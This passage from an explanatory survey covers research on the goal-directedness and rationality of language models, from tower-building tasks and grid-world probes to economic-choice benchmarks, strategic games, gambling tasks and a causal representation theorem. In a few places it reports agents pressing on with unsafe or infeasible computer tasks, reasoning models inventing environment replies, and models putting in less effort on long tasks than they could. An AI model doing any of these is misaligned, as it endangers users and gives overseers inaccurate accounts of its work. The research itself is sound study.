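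The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, though they say that establishing this would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. They also changed the system prompt of Gemini 2.0 Flash on Information Gathering. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, but it still fell far short of what its skills predicted. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its towers worse.

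### Whether separate skills predict the combined result

The method assumes that a short test shows what a model can do. But a model may try less than it could in the short test, which makes the prediction too low and its goal-directedness look too high. A model that measured every block only once, in both the skill test and the full task, could score 1. The height-estimation test has this problem, because Everitt and colleagues use it to measure ability but also treat the number of measurements in it as a sign of goal-directedness. The score is therefore best read as comparing a model's effort on long tasks with its effort on short ones.

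Another problem is that combining skills may itself be a skill. *Beyond the Leaderboard (2026)*, a review of failures in LLM agents, finds that agents that satisfy most of the individual constraints in a plan often fail the task as a whole. Some of these failures occur because errors accumulate. If ten independent steps each succeed 95 per cent of the time, all ten succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. The block simulations account for this by carrying errors from one step to the next, but they assume that the model attempts the right steps in the right order.

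Long conversations could also impair a model's skills. To check this, Everitt's group led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause of their worse performance on the whole task. Poor planning could still be a cause, because leading a model through the steps also does its planning for it. The researchers respond that the transcripts nearly always show the right overall approach, but they had to add a hint to three of the tasks before all the models reliably understood that their first arrangement might not be the best.

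### Measurements on 2026 models

The eight models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's replies. Reasoning may matter a great deal. *From Knowing to Acting (2026)* compares models' judgements about whether a task needs an external tool with whether they then use one. On a set of tasks that all needed a tool, the score for how far correct judgement exceeded correct action was 42.58 for the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the reasoning version.

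Newer experiments also show why the number of measurements a model makes is a poor guide to how well it pursues a goal. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a simulated laboratory that allowed 60 noisy measurements. The goal was to find the best of 160,000 candidates, most of which did not work. Measuring a promising candidate again guards against a lucky reading, but leaves one fewer measurement for new candidates. On an artificial set of candidates, two simple programs used 24 and 38 per cent of their measurements on repeats. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used between 75 and 94 per cent, GPT-6.1 Sol 44 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 14 per cent. All five models ended up with a worse candidate than either program did.

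Karim and Keon gave the three models that repeated candidates most often several kinds of help to find out why they did so. A running summary of the readings and an explanation of how candidates' values were related each changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced repeats in all three models, and with real protein data it led two of them to much better final choices. The models apparently repeated candidates because they were unable to come up with new ones, rather than because they were unwilling to explore. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains (2026)* supports a similar explanation. Reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces, but how strongly they intended to explore had no detectable correlation with how new or rare their choices were. The correlations became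 positive when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

Training may contribute to the problem. *Look Before You Leap (2026)* reports that training the small model Qwen3-4B to complete tasks reduced the share of checkpoints it discovered when told to explore its surroundings freely, from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent. A model that has learned to finish tasks quickly might well stop measuring blocks too soon.

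Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, separate recognizing a problem from acting on it. Four models ordered stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks, during which ports closed, suppliers failed and demand changed. The models had to infer these events from noisy weekly reports. Their score is

(cost of a simple rule − model's cost) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of a reference policy).

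The simple rule ignores the signs of trouble, while the reference policy updates exact probabilities using the same reports the model receives. In one run, the rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the rule, the model saved $562 and the reference policy saved $2,169, so the model's score was 562/2,169 = 0.26.

All four models named between 84 and 88 per cent of the hidden problems, usually in the week they began. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 on average and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, while Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.13 and −0.23, worse than ignoring the signs. Unlike goal-directedness, this score compares the model with an expert policy rather than with its own skills, so a low score could come from poor planning. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped ordering by sea because 104 units were already on their way, although it had recognized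 that the port holding them up was congested. This looks more like a reasoning error than a lack of effort.

### A grid world and the model's map of it

Another way to control for ability is to ask whether a model's actions make sense given its own picture of the situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received a complete text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and some were open while others were mazes. They made the whole grid visible because LLM agents, including frontier models, did badly when they could see only part of it, which made it hard to tell whether the agents lacked ability or were failing to pursue the goal.

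The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent in open grids to 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. The researchers then changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on any measure of performance, so the model did not seem to depend on the goal being in a particular direction.

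Further grids included a key, either as an intermediate goal or as a distraction. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key, whereas a random step in an open grid leads towards a given square about half the time. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Its success rate was 71.4 per cent with the key and 75.5 per cent without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance because there were only about 100 pairs of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt does not always override this association.

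The researchers then trained probes to read the map from the network's internal activity before the network began to reason. One probe, a small neural network, identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, but often missed walls. The researchers also worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

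This is a promising way to deal with the confounder, but the decoded map is a rough substitute for the model's beliefs. Overall, it accounted for 82.5 per cent of the model's moves, compared with about 87 per cent for the real grid. The researchers attribute this gap to reducing a blurred position to the single most likely square. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, though allowing more positions also tends to make more moves count as correct. As with the Othello probes, these results don't show whether the model uses the map.

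A separate probe predicted the model's first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted the first five moves exactly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. The network therefore carries some information about a plan several steps long, though not much.

### The instructed goal and the model's own preferences

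A high score in these tests shows that a model works well towards the goal in its prompt, but not that it would pursue that goal unprompted or that it prefers tall towers to short ones. Pursuing a given goal can differ greatly from acting on a preference. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, a direct appeal for effort greatly improved models' writing, but the promise of an outcome they ranked highly did not.

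A low score doesn't mean the model is indifferent to the goal either, because it may be balancing that goal against others. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring blocks many times. In the constructed example, suppose model A would need six more measurements to raise its average from 16.6 to 16.9 cm. If it would give up more than 0.05 cm of height to avoid each measurement, stopping early is its best choice. Its goal-directedness could then be 1 for building a tall tower with few measurements, even though it is 0.67 for building the tallest tower.

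Some agents also pursue instructions too persistently. *Just Do It!? (2025)* tested computer-use agents on tasks where continuing was infeasible, unsafe or unreliable. On average, the models showed an intention to continue anyway in 80.8 per cent of cases. The paper calls this "blind goal-directedness", but an agent that attempts an impossible task without checking whether it can be done may have the same fault as one that builds a tower without measuring the blocks.

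### Inferring a goal from behaviour

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposed an earlier measure that doesn't require a specified goal. The measure is based on whether a policy is nearly optimal for many simple reward functions. The reward functions have to be simple because any policy is optimal for a reward function that rewards exactly what the policy does. A reward function counts as simple if it is sparse, meaning that only a few states or transitions carry any reward.

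One version of the measure compares two ways of generating a policy. The first draws a random sparse reward function and finds a nearly optimal policy for it. The second chooses every action at random. Goal-directedness is then

G(π) = P(π | sparse reward) / P(π | random actions).

Calculating this directly would require going through a vast number of reward functions, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell which method produced a policy. If the training set has equal numbers of each kind of policy, and the classifier assigns a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, then G = p/(1 − p) by Bayes's rule. For example, a probability of 80 per cent gives a score of 4.

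In small artificial environments with ten states and four actions, policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed reached more states and were less likely to stay in the same one. The method was much less direct for LLMs. Xu and Rivera trained copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring either every token or only one or ten random tokens, and trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their internal activity. This classifier could still distinguish copies trained on a second set of problems. This shows that the style of training leaves a detectable trace, but the link between scoring few tokens and having goals rests only on an analogy with sparse rewards.

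Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No path leads to cheese, so searching for it looks the same as wandering at random. The formula based on separate skills gives an undefined score of 0/0 here, because the actual, predicted and random results are all equal. They also ask how finely to describe a goal. A tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, to win by a large margin or to win quickly. They conclude that a score reflects how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has on its own.

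Experiments can rule out some of these descriptions. If the player keeps attacking when a safe shot would secure the match, she probably wants more than to win. No finite set of tests can exclude every alternative, but utility functions fitted to purchases have the same limitation and can still be useful for prediction. An observer who thinks that model A is trying to take fewer measurements can estimate how much reward it will give up to avoid each one, then change the heights of the blocks or the reward for a taller tower and predict when it will stop measuring. If the estimate has to be changed for every new task, the supposed goal only describes what the model has already done.

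## Whether the same rationality holds across tasks and wordings

An estimate of what an LLM wants or believes is most useful if it carries over from one task to another. The claim that LLMs are approximately rational "across a wide range of environments" may not imply that it does, because the claim can be read in three ways. It may mean only that a model's choices are coherent within a given task, such as dividing a budget. It may mean that they are coherent within every task in the range. Or it may mean that one set of preferences and beliefs explains the choices in all of these tasks.

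### Coherent in every task, with no common preferences

Suppose an LLM manages a client's money in two tasks. In the investment task, the client can exchange all their savings for a fund that is equally likely to pay €200 or nothing. The model buys the fund whenever the savings are below €100. In the insurance task, the client owns a €200 painting that has a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed, and can pay a premium to insure it for its full value. The model buys the insurance whenever the premium leaves the client with more than €50.

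Each rule is coherent. The investment choices maximize expected money. The insurance choices maximize the expected square root of money, which makes an even chance of €200 or nothing worth the same as a certain €50, since ½ × √200 = √50. But when the certain amount is €80, the model gives it up for the gamble in the investment task and pays a €120 premium to avoid the same gamble in the insurance task. The client's possible final amounts and their probabilities are the same in both tasks, so no single utility function for money explains both choices.

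A single utility function could fit both tasks if it depended on whether the prompt mentions investment or insurance. But it would not predict the model's choices if the same gamble appeared as a lottery ticket or a pension plan.

### Testing many elements of rationality

Most experiments on LLMs cover one or two kinds of decision. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divides the economics of rational choice into 64 "elements", ranging from arithmetic and probability, through the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, to game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The elements form a hierarchy, so researchers can trace a failure on a complex element to the simpler skills it requires. Each element has its own score, and users choose which elements and measures go into a "report card" for their purpose. The first experiment tested 14 LLMs of different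 sizes.

In *STEER-ME*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) added 58 elements about markets in which no single buyer or seller can influence prices. They tested 27 LLMs, though not all on every element. The questions came from ten subject areas, including medicine and gambling, and were written in the first, second and third person. According to a talk announcement from MS2Discovery (2025), a Canadian research institute, the combined project covers 124 elements and 28 models.

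In STEER-ME, accuracy varied a lot between elements but generally changed little with the subject area or grammatical person. The most accurate model was o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, though it was tested on only 13 elements. It did well even on elements where every other model scored close to chance. No other model was consistently ahead, and even large models did badly on at least a few elements.

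An average over elements can hide consistent failure on one of them. A model that is always right on 19 elements and always wrong on the twentieth averages 95 per cent, but it is not coherent in every task.

### Answering questions about choice and choosing

Even perfect scores on these questions would tell us little about a model's own preferences. A typical question supplies the goal, such as a manager's profit or a shopper's utility function, and asks for the best decision. In people, the ability to answer such questions is neither necessary nor sufficient for shopping consistently.

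GPT-4o's choices in Wang and colleagues' budget experiments were almost perfectly consistent, but it got only 33.2 per cent of STEER-ME's profit-maximization questions right, when guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. The profit questions are harder because each has one right answer and may need calculus, while a model can divide budgets consistently by following a simple rule.

Raman and colleagues checked a sample of correct answers to these questions from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In every one, the model had put each of the listed options into the profit formula and picked the one with the highest result, instead of working out the optimum. The researchers call this "cheating", which is fair for an economics exam, but comparing the available options and choosing the best is what utility maximization requires of a decision-maker.

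The shortcut depends on someone else supplying a short list of options. When the options stayed hidden until GPT-4o had finished reasoning, its accuracy fell to 27.1 per cent. When models had to write their own answers, none got more than 10 per cent right, although o1-preview was not tested this way. A model may therefore be better at choosing from a list than at pursuing the same goal in an open-ended task.

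Some wrong answers were correct solutions to a different problem. The task in one element is to find the cheapest way to reach a given level of satisfaction. In about half of its wrong answers to this task, GPT-4o instead found the greatest satisfaction a given budget could buy, which is the more familiar textbook problem. Someone who saw only the answers might think the model had a different goal, when it had probably misread the question.

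### Different standards in different fields

Earlier work on LLM rationality usually stayed within one field. Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi (2024), for example, studied cognitive biases using tests from cognitive psychology. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected questionnaires, puzzles and games from psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and collective rationality (how well groups cooperate and pool their knowledge). They converted the results to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared them with published human scores.

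Larger and newer models generally did better. GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5 were less prone than people to most of the decision-making biases, but people were better at inductive, deductive and causal reasoning. Models scored between 0.36 and 0.78 in game theory, with most below the human figure of 0.72. Nearly all the models scored above people at cooperation and coordination. All these models are now old. Zhou and colleagues also warn that some may have been trained on the questionnaires and reproduced memorized answers.

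A preference for everyone to do well could explain both the low scores in game theory and the high scores for cooperation. In a public goods game, players can keep their tokens or put them into a common pot, which grows and is then shared. In the game theory domain, players are rated as more rational the more tokens they keep. They also score higher for betraying their partner in the prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal always pays the individual more but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual betrayal. The collective domain includes an indefinitely repeated version of the same dilemma, but there players are scored on their combined earnings.

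Another reason for the high cooperation scores, Zhou and colleagues suggest, is that LLMs vary their strategies less than people do. Either way, how evenly a model scores across domains does not settle whether it has a single set of preferences, because the scores measure distance from a standard that the researchers chose, and that standard changes from one domain to the next.

### Guessing what other players will do

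In the *beauty contest* game, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a given fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and everybody picks at random, the average is about 50 and the target about 33. Players who expect this pick 33, players who expect the others to pick 33 pick 22, and so on towards 0. Everybody picking 0 is a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that no player can gain by changing their number while the others keep theirs.

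Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five models 16 versions of the game from earlier experiments on people, with 50 runs of each. The average numbers in four versions were:

| Version | People | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 students, half the average | 27.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
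| 18 students, two thirds | 36.7 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Two economics students, two thirds | 35.6 | 21.7 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
| Two conference attendees, two thirds | 21.7 | 13.9 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

Lower numbers are closer to the equilibrium, and Zhou and colleagues score them as more rational. But to win, a player has to predict what the others will choose. In the second row, people's average of 36.7 puts the target at about 24. The two GPT models came closest to it, while Llama, which was nearest the equilibrium, would have lost badly. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes this as playing "too smart". The researchers also tested Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, and *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the largest chose numbers much closer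 to 0. This trend could make larger models do worse against ordinary people.

With only two players, the best choice doesn't depend on beliefs about the opponent. The average lies halfway between the two numbers, and two thirds of the average lies below that midpoint, so the lower number always wins. Picking 0 therefore never loses, though it can tie. This makes it *weakly dominant*, meaning that it is at least as good as any other choice whatever the opponent does, and sometimes better. Yet all five models picked numbers 4 to 18 points higher against students than against conference attendees.

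The prompt may partly explain the error, because it described the model as having the same skills, knowledge and education as its opponents. A model playing a first-year student may therefore have picked a typical student's number. Describing only the opponents would help distinguish a misunderstanding of the game from accurate role-play. Among the conference attendees, the average and spread of Llama's answers fit 48 zeros and two answers of 22, so it nearly always chose correctly. However, Dolan reports that no model's explanation correctly identified the dominant strategy. Llama's choices were better than its stated reasoning.

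The models' beliefs about groups of people also seem to depend on how a prompt describes them. Two of the 16 versions have 18 players and a target of two thirds of the average, but in one the opponents are undergraduates from various faculties and in the other they are first-year economics students. All five models chose higher numbers against the economics students, and Llama's average rose from 2.8 to 15.9. But among people, the average was lower for the economics students, at 29.3 compared with 36.7. The two groups of people took part in different experiments, so the difference between them may have other causes.

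### The same models in different gambles

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares five models with 360 people on three tasks from experimental psychology. Two of the tasks involve gambling, so they give a rough test of whether a model's attitude to risk carries over from one to the other.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks for 80 rounds. Two decks pay more per draw but carry penalties that make them worse in the long run, and players have to learn this from experience. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did. Li and colleagues also fitted a formula to estimate loss aversion, meaning how much more a loss affects later choices than an equal gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were more loss averse than people, and GPT-4o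 was about as loss averse as people.

In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players know the odds. They see ten red or blue boxes, one of which hides a coin, then pick a colour and bet 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95 per cent of their points. The models almost always picked the more common colour, but their bets varied much less with the odds than people's did. Whether the split was six to four or nine to one, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 per cent and Claude more than 60 per cent. GPT-4o generally bet less than half. Gemini usually bet less than 30 per cent, though it bet more when the odds were good. Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were strongly risk-seeking according to the formula fitted to this task.

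Three of the models were more sensitive to losses than people were in the card game, but took greater risks than people did in the betting game. Anyone predicting their bets from the card game would have expected caution. This difference doesn't prove that their preferences changed, because the card-game formula measures reactions to past losses, while the betting formula measures choices between known odds. Fitting a single formula to both games would be a more direct test, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

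o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet almost as a player indifferent to risk would, since always betting 95 per cent on the more common colour maximizes the expected number of points. A more cautious player, whose utility is the logarithm of the points, should bet 25 per cent when the split is six to four and 75 per cent when it is nine to one. People's bets rose with the odds in this way. Moderate bets that hardly change with the odds, such as GPT-4o's, are difficult to explain with either utility function, because a player too cautious to bet the maximum at poor odds should normally bet more when the odds are much better.

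### Framing and personas

A *framing effect* occurs when people choose differently between the same options because the description has changed. In the classic example, many people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of 600 lives to a gamble on saving everybody, but prefer the gamble when the same programme is described as letting 400 people die. Zhou and colleagues tested models for decision-making biases, including framing, and the better models avoided most of them. But these puzzles are famous, and a model that recognizes one may give the textbook answer without having stable preferences. A better test would use new choices that differ only in wording, such as the investment and insurance tasks.

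Li and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4o. They changed the temperature, multiplied the scores or added a constant to them, moved the tasks into medical and economic settings, and assigned the model different ages, genders, ethnicities and attitudes to risk. They tested 19 variations of each gambling task, with ten runs each, and the main patterns stayed the same. This is good evidence of stability in one model. However, it is unclear how fully GPT-4o adopted the attitudes to risk it was given, since a person told to act cautiously should bet less.

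Wording has mattered more in other experiments. In the portfolio choices described earlier, presenting the same figures as a compact table nearly eliminated Llama 3.1 8B's aversion to risk. In the beauty contest, describing the players as sad moved the models' averages by 2 to 14 points, with Gemini's rising from nearly 0 to 13.7. Real sadness had little effect on human players in the experiment that Alekseenko and colleagues replicated.

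It is reasonable for a persona to change a model's preferences. If a prompt asks for a cautious investor, the model should show the same caution in insurance, investment and betting. Wang and colleagues found that budget choices stayed consistent under role prompts, but this is a weaker result because it shows only coherence within each role. An observer could then attribute one set of preferences to each persona, though not to the model as a whole.

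Changes in reasoning ability are harder to reconcile with rationality than changes in goals. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* tested 22 models on strategic games and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus reasoned better when given a female identity, whereas Gemini 2.0 reasoned worse when given some minority sexualities. A player's gender or sexuality doesn't affect which move is best. To predict these models' decisions, an observer would have to know how each persona affects reasoning as well as what the persona wants.

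### Stated and enacted preferences

If one set of preferences explains all of a model's behaviour, its answers about itself should also help predict what it does. Zhou and colleagues found that all their models described themselves as more rational decision-makers than people do. On another questionnaire, all except GPT-4 also rated themselves as more inclined than people to rely on intuition. These answers can be consistent, because somebody can value both reason and intuition, but a model that tends to agree with whatever statement it reads would give the same answers.

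The mismatch was clearer in the questionnaires on risk. The models rated all kinds of activity as very risky, including recreational ones such as extreme sports. When asked whether they would take such risks, they were often less cautious than those ratings would suggest. Both sets of answers are only statements, since a chatbot can't take part in physical activities.

Experiments that require the model to act, such as Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition and Pal and colleagues' bets, have found similar gaps. One of these gaps may look coherent if, for example, the model believes that market odds are well informed, but any such explanation also has to predict what the model does in other tasks.

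### The comparison with people

People fail many of these tests too, but economists still usefully describe them as approximately rational. In the two-player beauty contest, only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of audience members at academic conferences on decision-making picked 0. Alekseenko and colleagues also cite research showing that people who reason well in one family of games often don't in another. Requiring an LLM to have one perfectly stable set of preferences would therefore hold it to a standard that no person meets.

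The comparison shows that a single framing effect or strategic mistake doesn't prove that an LLM has no preferences. It also shows that LLMs need not be exactly rational for the description to be useful. On some tasks, such as the budget experiments and the Iowa Gambling Task, they are closer to the rational standard than people are.

Economists have studied human departures from rationality for decades and can often correct for them when predicting behaviour, but the same corrections may fail for LLMs. In the third of Li and colleagues' tasks, players sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed without notice. People's errors were mostly random slips, while every model except DeepSeek-R1 erred mostly by sticking to the old rule. The flat bets and the strong reactions to the word "sad" are also unlike typical human behaviour.

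A person carries memories, tastes and a bank balance from one decision to the next. Somebody who overpays for insurance has less to invest, and may notice if the two decisions are inconsistent. Two conversations with the same LLM share weights, but they may involve different personas and users' goals, and often neither has access to the other. Any consistency between them has to come from the weights or the prompts.

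An experiment could measure whether people's preferences carry over between tasks better than LLMs' do. Researchers could estimate each player's caution from the card game, use that estimate to predict the player's bets when the odds are known, and compare the prediction errors for people and models. They can't test this with Li and colleagues' data, because each of the 360 participants did only one of the three tasks.

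## When preferences over actions reveal a causal model

Someone who flips a switch to light a room must want light and believe that the switch controls the lamp. Most of the experiments described so far leave out beliefs about causes, because the prompt states what each option leads to, such as a bundle of goods or a portfolio with a given return. In most real decisions, an agent has to work out the consequences of its actions. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, prove that if an agent's preferences over actions satisfy five axioms, there is a causal model under which those preferences maximize expected utility. The result was published that November as *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*. A *representation theorem* is a proof that any choices satisfying certain axioms fit a particular kind of model, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is another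 example.

### A switch and a lamp

Let X be a switch and Y a lamp, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Both start off. The chooser gains 10 units of utility if the lamp is on and loses 1 if the switch is on. The chooser can intervene on either variable or on both. For example, do(Y = 1) turns the lamp on without touching the switch, perhaps with a battery. The action do(X = 1, Y = 0) turns the switch on but keeps the lamp off, perhaps by removing the bulb.

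Suppose the chooser is indifferent between flipping the switch, do(X = 1), and flipping it while also forcing the lamp on, do(X = 1, Y = 1), and prefers both to flipping it while forcing the lamp off, do(X = 1, Y = 0). The chooser then acts as if the switch lights the lamp, because forcing the lamp on adds no value once the switch is flipped. If it expected the lamp to stay dark, it would instead be indifferent between do(X = 1) and do(X = 1, Y = 0).

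The chooser is also indifferent between do(Y = 1) and do(Y = 1, X = 0), and prefers both to do(Y = 1, X = 1). It therefore acts as if lighting the lamp leaves the switch off. The equation Y = X, with the switch off unless somebody flips it, explains all of these preferences:

| Action | Switch afterwards | Lamp afterwards | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Off | Off | 0 |
| do(X = 1) or do(X = 1, Y = 1) | On | On | 9 |
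| do(X = 1, Y = 0) | On | Off | −1 |
| do(Y = 1) or do(Y = 1, X = 0) | Off | On | 10 |

Watching the switch and the lamp without intervening would show only that they always match. The chooser's preferences also show which one the chooser believes controls the other.

### Actions and their expected utility

Halpern and Piermont use structural causal models in which each variable has finitely many possible values and nobody can intervene on the outside factors. A *context* gives a value to every outside factor, and the equations then determine the values of all other variables. An *atom* is a description that gives a value to every variable, including the outside factors.

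The simplest actions set one or more variables to chosen values, or do nothing. The agent can combine any two actions A and B into "if φ then A else B", where φ is a statement about the variables before the agent intervenes. It can combine the results again, without limit.

Halpern and Piermont illustrate this with the US Federal Reserve, which must choose a high or low interest rate without knowing whether growth is high or low. In their example, a high rate prevents inflation but causes unemployment if growth is low. To the Fed, a high rate is worth 2 if growth is high and 0 if it is low, while a low rate is worth 1 either way. If high growth has probability p, the high rate has an expected utility of 2p, so the Fed prefers it only when p is above one half. The plan "if growth is high then set a high rate, else set a low rate" has an expected utility of 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, which is higher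 than that of either fixed rate unless the Fed is already certain about growth.

The example starts from a causal model and derives preferences, whereas the theorem starts from preferences and derives a model M, a probability p(c) for each context c, and a utility u for each atom. Together they represent the preferences if the agent considers A at least as good as B, written A ≿ B, exactly when

Σ p(c) · u(r(A, c)) ≥ Σ p(c) · u(r(B, c)), summed over all contexts c.

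Here r(A, c) is the atom that results, according to M, when the agent takes action A in context c.

### The five axioms

*Cancellation* covers ordinary consistency. Let h(A, a) be the intervention that action A prescribes in atom a, and let double braces mark a list in which repetitions count but order does not. For any actions A₁ to Aₙ and B₁ to Bₙ, the axiom requires that

if {{h(A₁, a), …, h(Aₙ, a)}} = {{h(B₁, a), …, h(Bₙ, a)}} for every atom a, and Aᵢ ≿ Bᵢ for every i < n, then Bₙ ≿ Aₙ.

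Under the axiom, if two lists of actions prescribe the same interventions equally often in every atom, the first list can't be at least as good as the second at every position and strictly better at the last. Comparing the list A, B, C with the list B, C, A gives transitivity. With one action in each list, the axiom requires indifference between two descriptions of the same plan. For example, "if the lamp is off, flip the switch, else do nothing" must be exactly as good as "if the lamp is on, do nothing, else flip the switch".

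The other axioms use a shorthand. For a list of variables W and another variable Z, write do(W = w) ⇝ₐ (Z = z) if the agent is indifferent between

"if a then do(W = w)" and "if a then do(W = w, Z = z)".

This means that, starting from atom a, the agent acts as if setting W to w results in Z = z. In the lamp example, do(X = 1) ⇝ₐ (Y = 1).

*Model uniqueness* requires that, for each context c, at most one atom containing c is non-null. An atom a is null if the agent is indifferent between "if a then A" and "if a then B" for all actions A and B, as people are about plans for situations they consider impossible. So once the outside factors are fixed, an agent who satisfies the axiom considers at most one arrangement of the other variables possible.

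*Definiteness* requires that, for every atom a, every intervention do(W = w) and every variable Z outside W, there is some value z such that do(W = w) ⇝ₐ (Z = z). For example, if someone flips the switch, the lamp must be on or off.

*Centeredness* requires that setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else. If a(W) and a(Z) are the values of W and Z in atom a, then do(W = a(W)) ⇝ₐ (Z = a(Z)). For example, when the switch and the lamp are both off, setting the switch to off must be exactly as good as doing nothing.

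*Recursivity* rules out causal circles. A variable V leaves Z unaffected in atom a if, for every do(W = w) on the other variables and all values v and z,

do(W = w) ⇝ₐ (Z = z) if and only if do(W = w, V = v) ⇝ₐ (Z = z).

Otherwise, V affects Z. When the effects from all atoms are combined, no chain of effects may lead from a variable back to itself. For example, an agent cannot act as if the switch controls the lamp and the lamp also controls the switch.

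### From the axioms to a model

Halpern and Piermont prove that a preference relation satisfies the five axioms if and only if some causal model, probability and utility represent it. Their proof uses an idea from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who held that "if the switch were on, the lamp would be lit" is true if, among the possible worlds where the switch is on, the lamp is lit in those most like ours. Halpern and Piermont use the agent's preferences to rank atoms by how close they are to the current one. They show that the agent values an intervention exactly as much as setting every variable to its value in the closest atom where the intervention holds. They then get the probabilities and utilities from an earlier theorem by Adam Bjorndahl and Halpern, and finally convert the ranking into equations.

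Several causal models may fit the same preferences. Suppose an indicator light beside the switch is currently off, and the chooser doesn't care about it. In one model the light comes on with the switch, and in another it is always off. The chooser is indifferent between flipping the switch with the light on and flipping it with the light off, so its preferences cannot distinguish the two models. *Strong definiteness* rules out such cases by requiring that, in every non-null atom, exactly one value z satisfies do(W = w) ⇝ₐ (Z = z). The preferences then determine what every intervention would do in each context the chooser considers possible.

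Ties like this also expose a flaw in the theorem as stated. Suppose the chooser doesn't mind flipping the switch and cares only about the lamp. It is then indifferent between do(Y = 1) and do(Y = 1, X = 1). In the shorthand, lighting the lamp "results in" both a flipped switch and an unflipped one. Doing nothing does not result in a flipped switch, because flipping it would light the lamp and make the chooser better off. By the definition above, the lamp therefore affects the switch. The switch also affects the lamp, so recursivity fails, even though the equation Y = X explains every choice.

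The axioms are thus sufficient for a causal model but not always necessary. Halpern and Piermont also claim that strong definiteness is necessary for a unique model, but the free switch is a counterexample to that too. The choices show that the switch controls the lamp, so the lamp cannot control the switch in a model without circles, and only one model remains. An experimenter can avoid both problems by setting prices so that no two outcomes are worth the same, as the cost of 1 ensures in the original example.

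### Bets and datasets instead of preferred outcomes

Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, identifies causal beliefs from bets. The chooser first picks a policy that fixes some variables and leaves the rest to nature, then bets money on those. The chooser believes education causes earnings if changing a person's education, with every other variable held fixed, changes which bets on earnings the chooser prefers. Betting on the earnings of someone who chose to go to college is different, because that choice may also be a sign of ability.

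Schenone's axioms concern conditional independence, meaning here that the chooser places no value on a further piece of information. If neither of two variables causes the other, then once the chooser knows the causes of both, learning one should not help it predict the other. But learning about a direct cause the chooser doesn't yet know should always have some value. Together with a ban on causal cycles, such axioms yield a unique graph with arrows from causes to effects.

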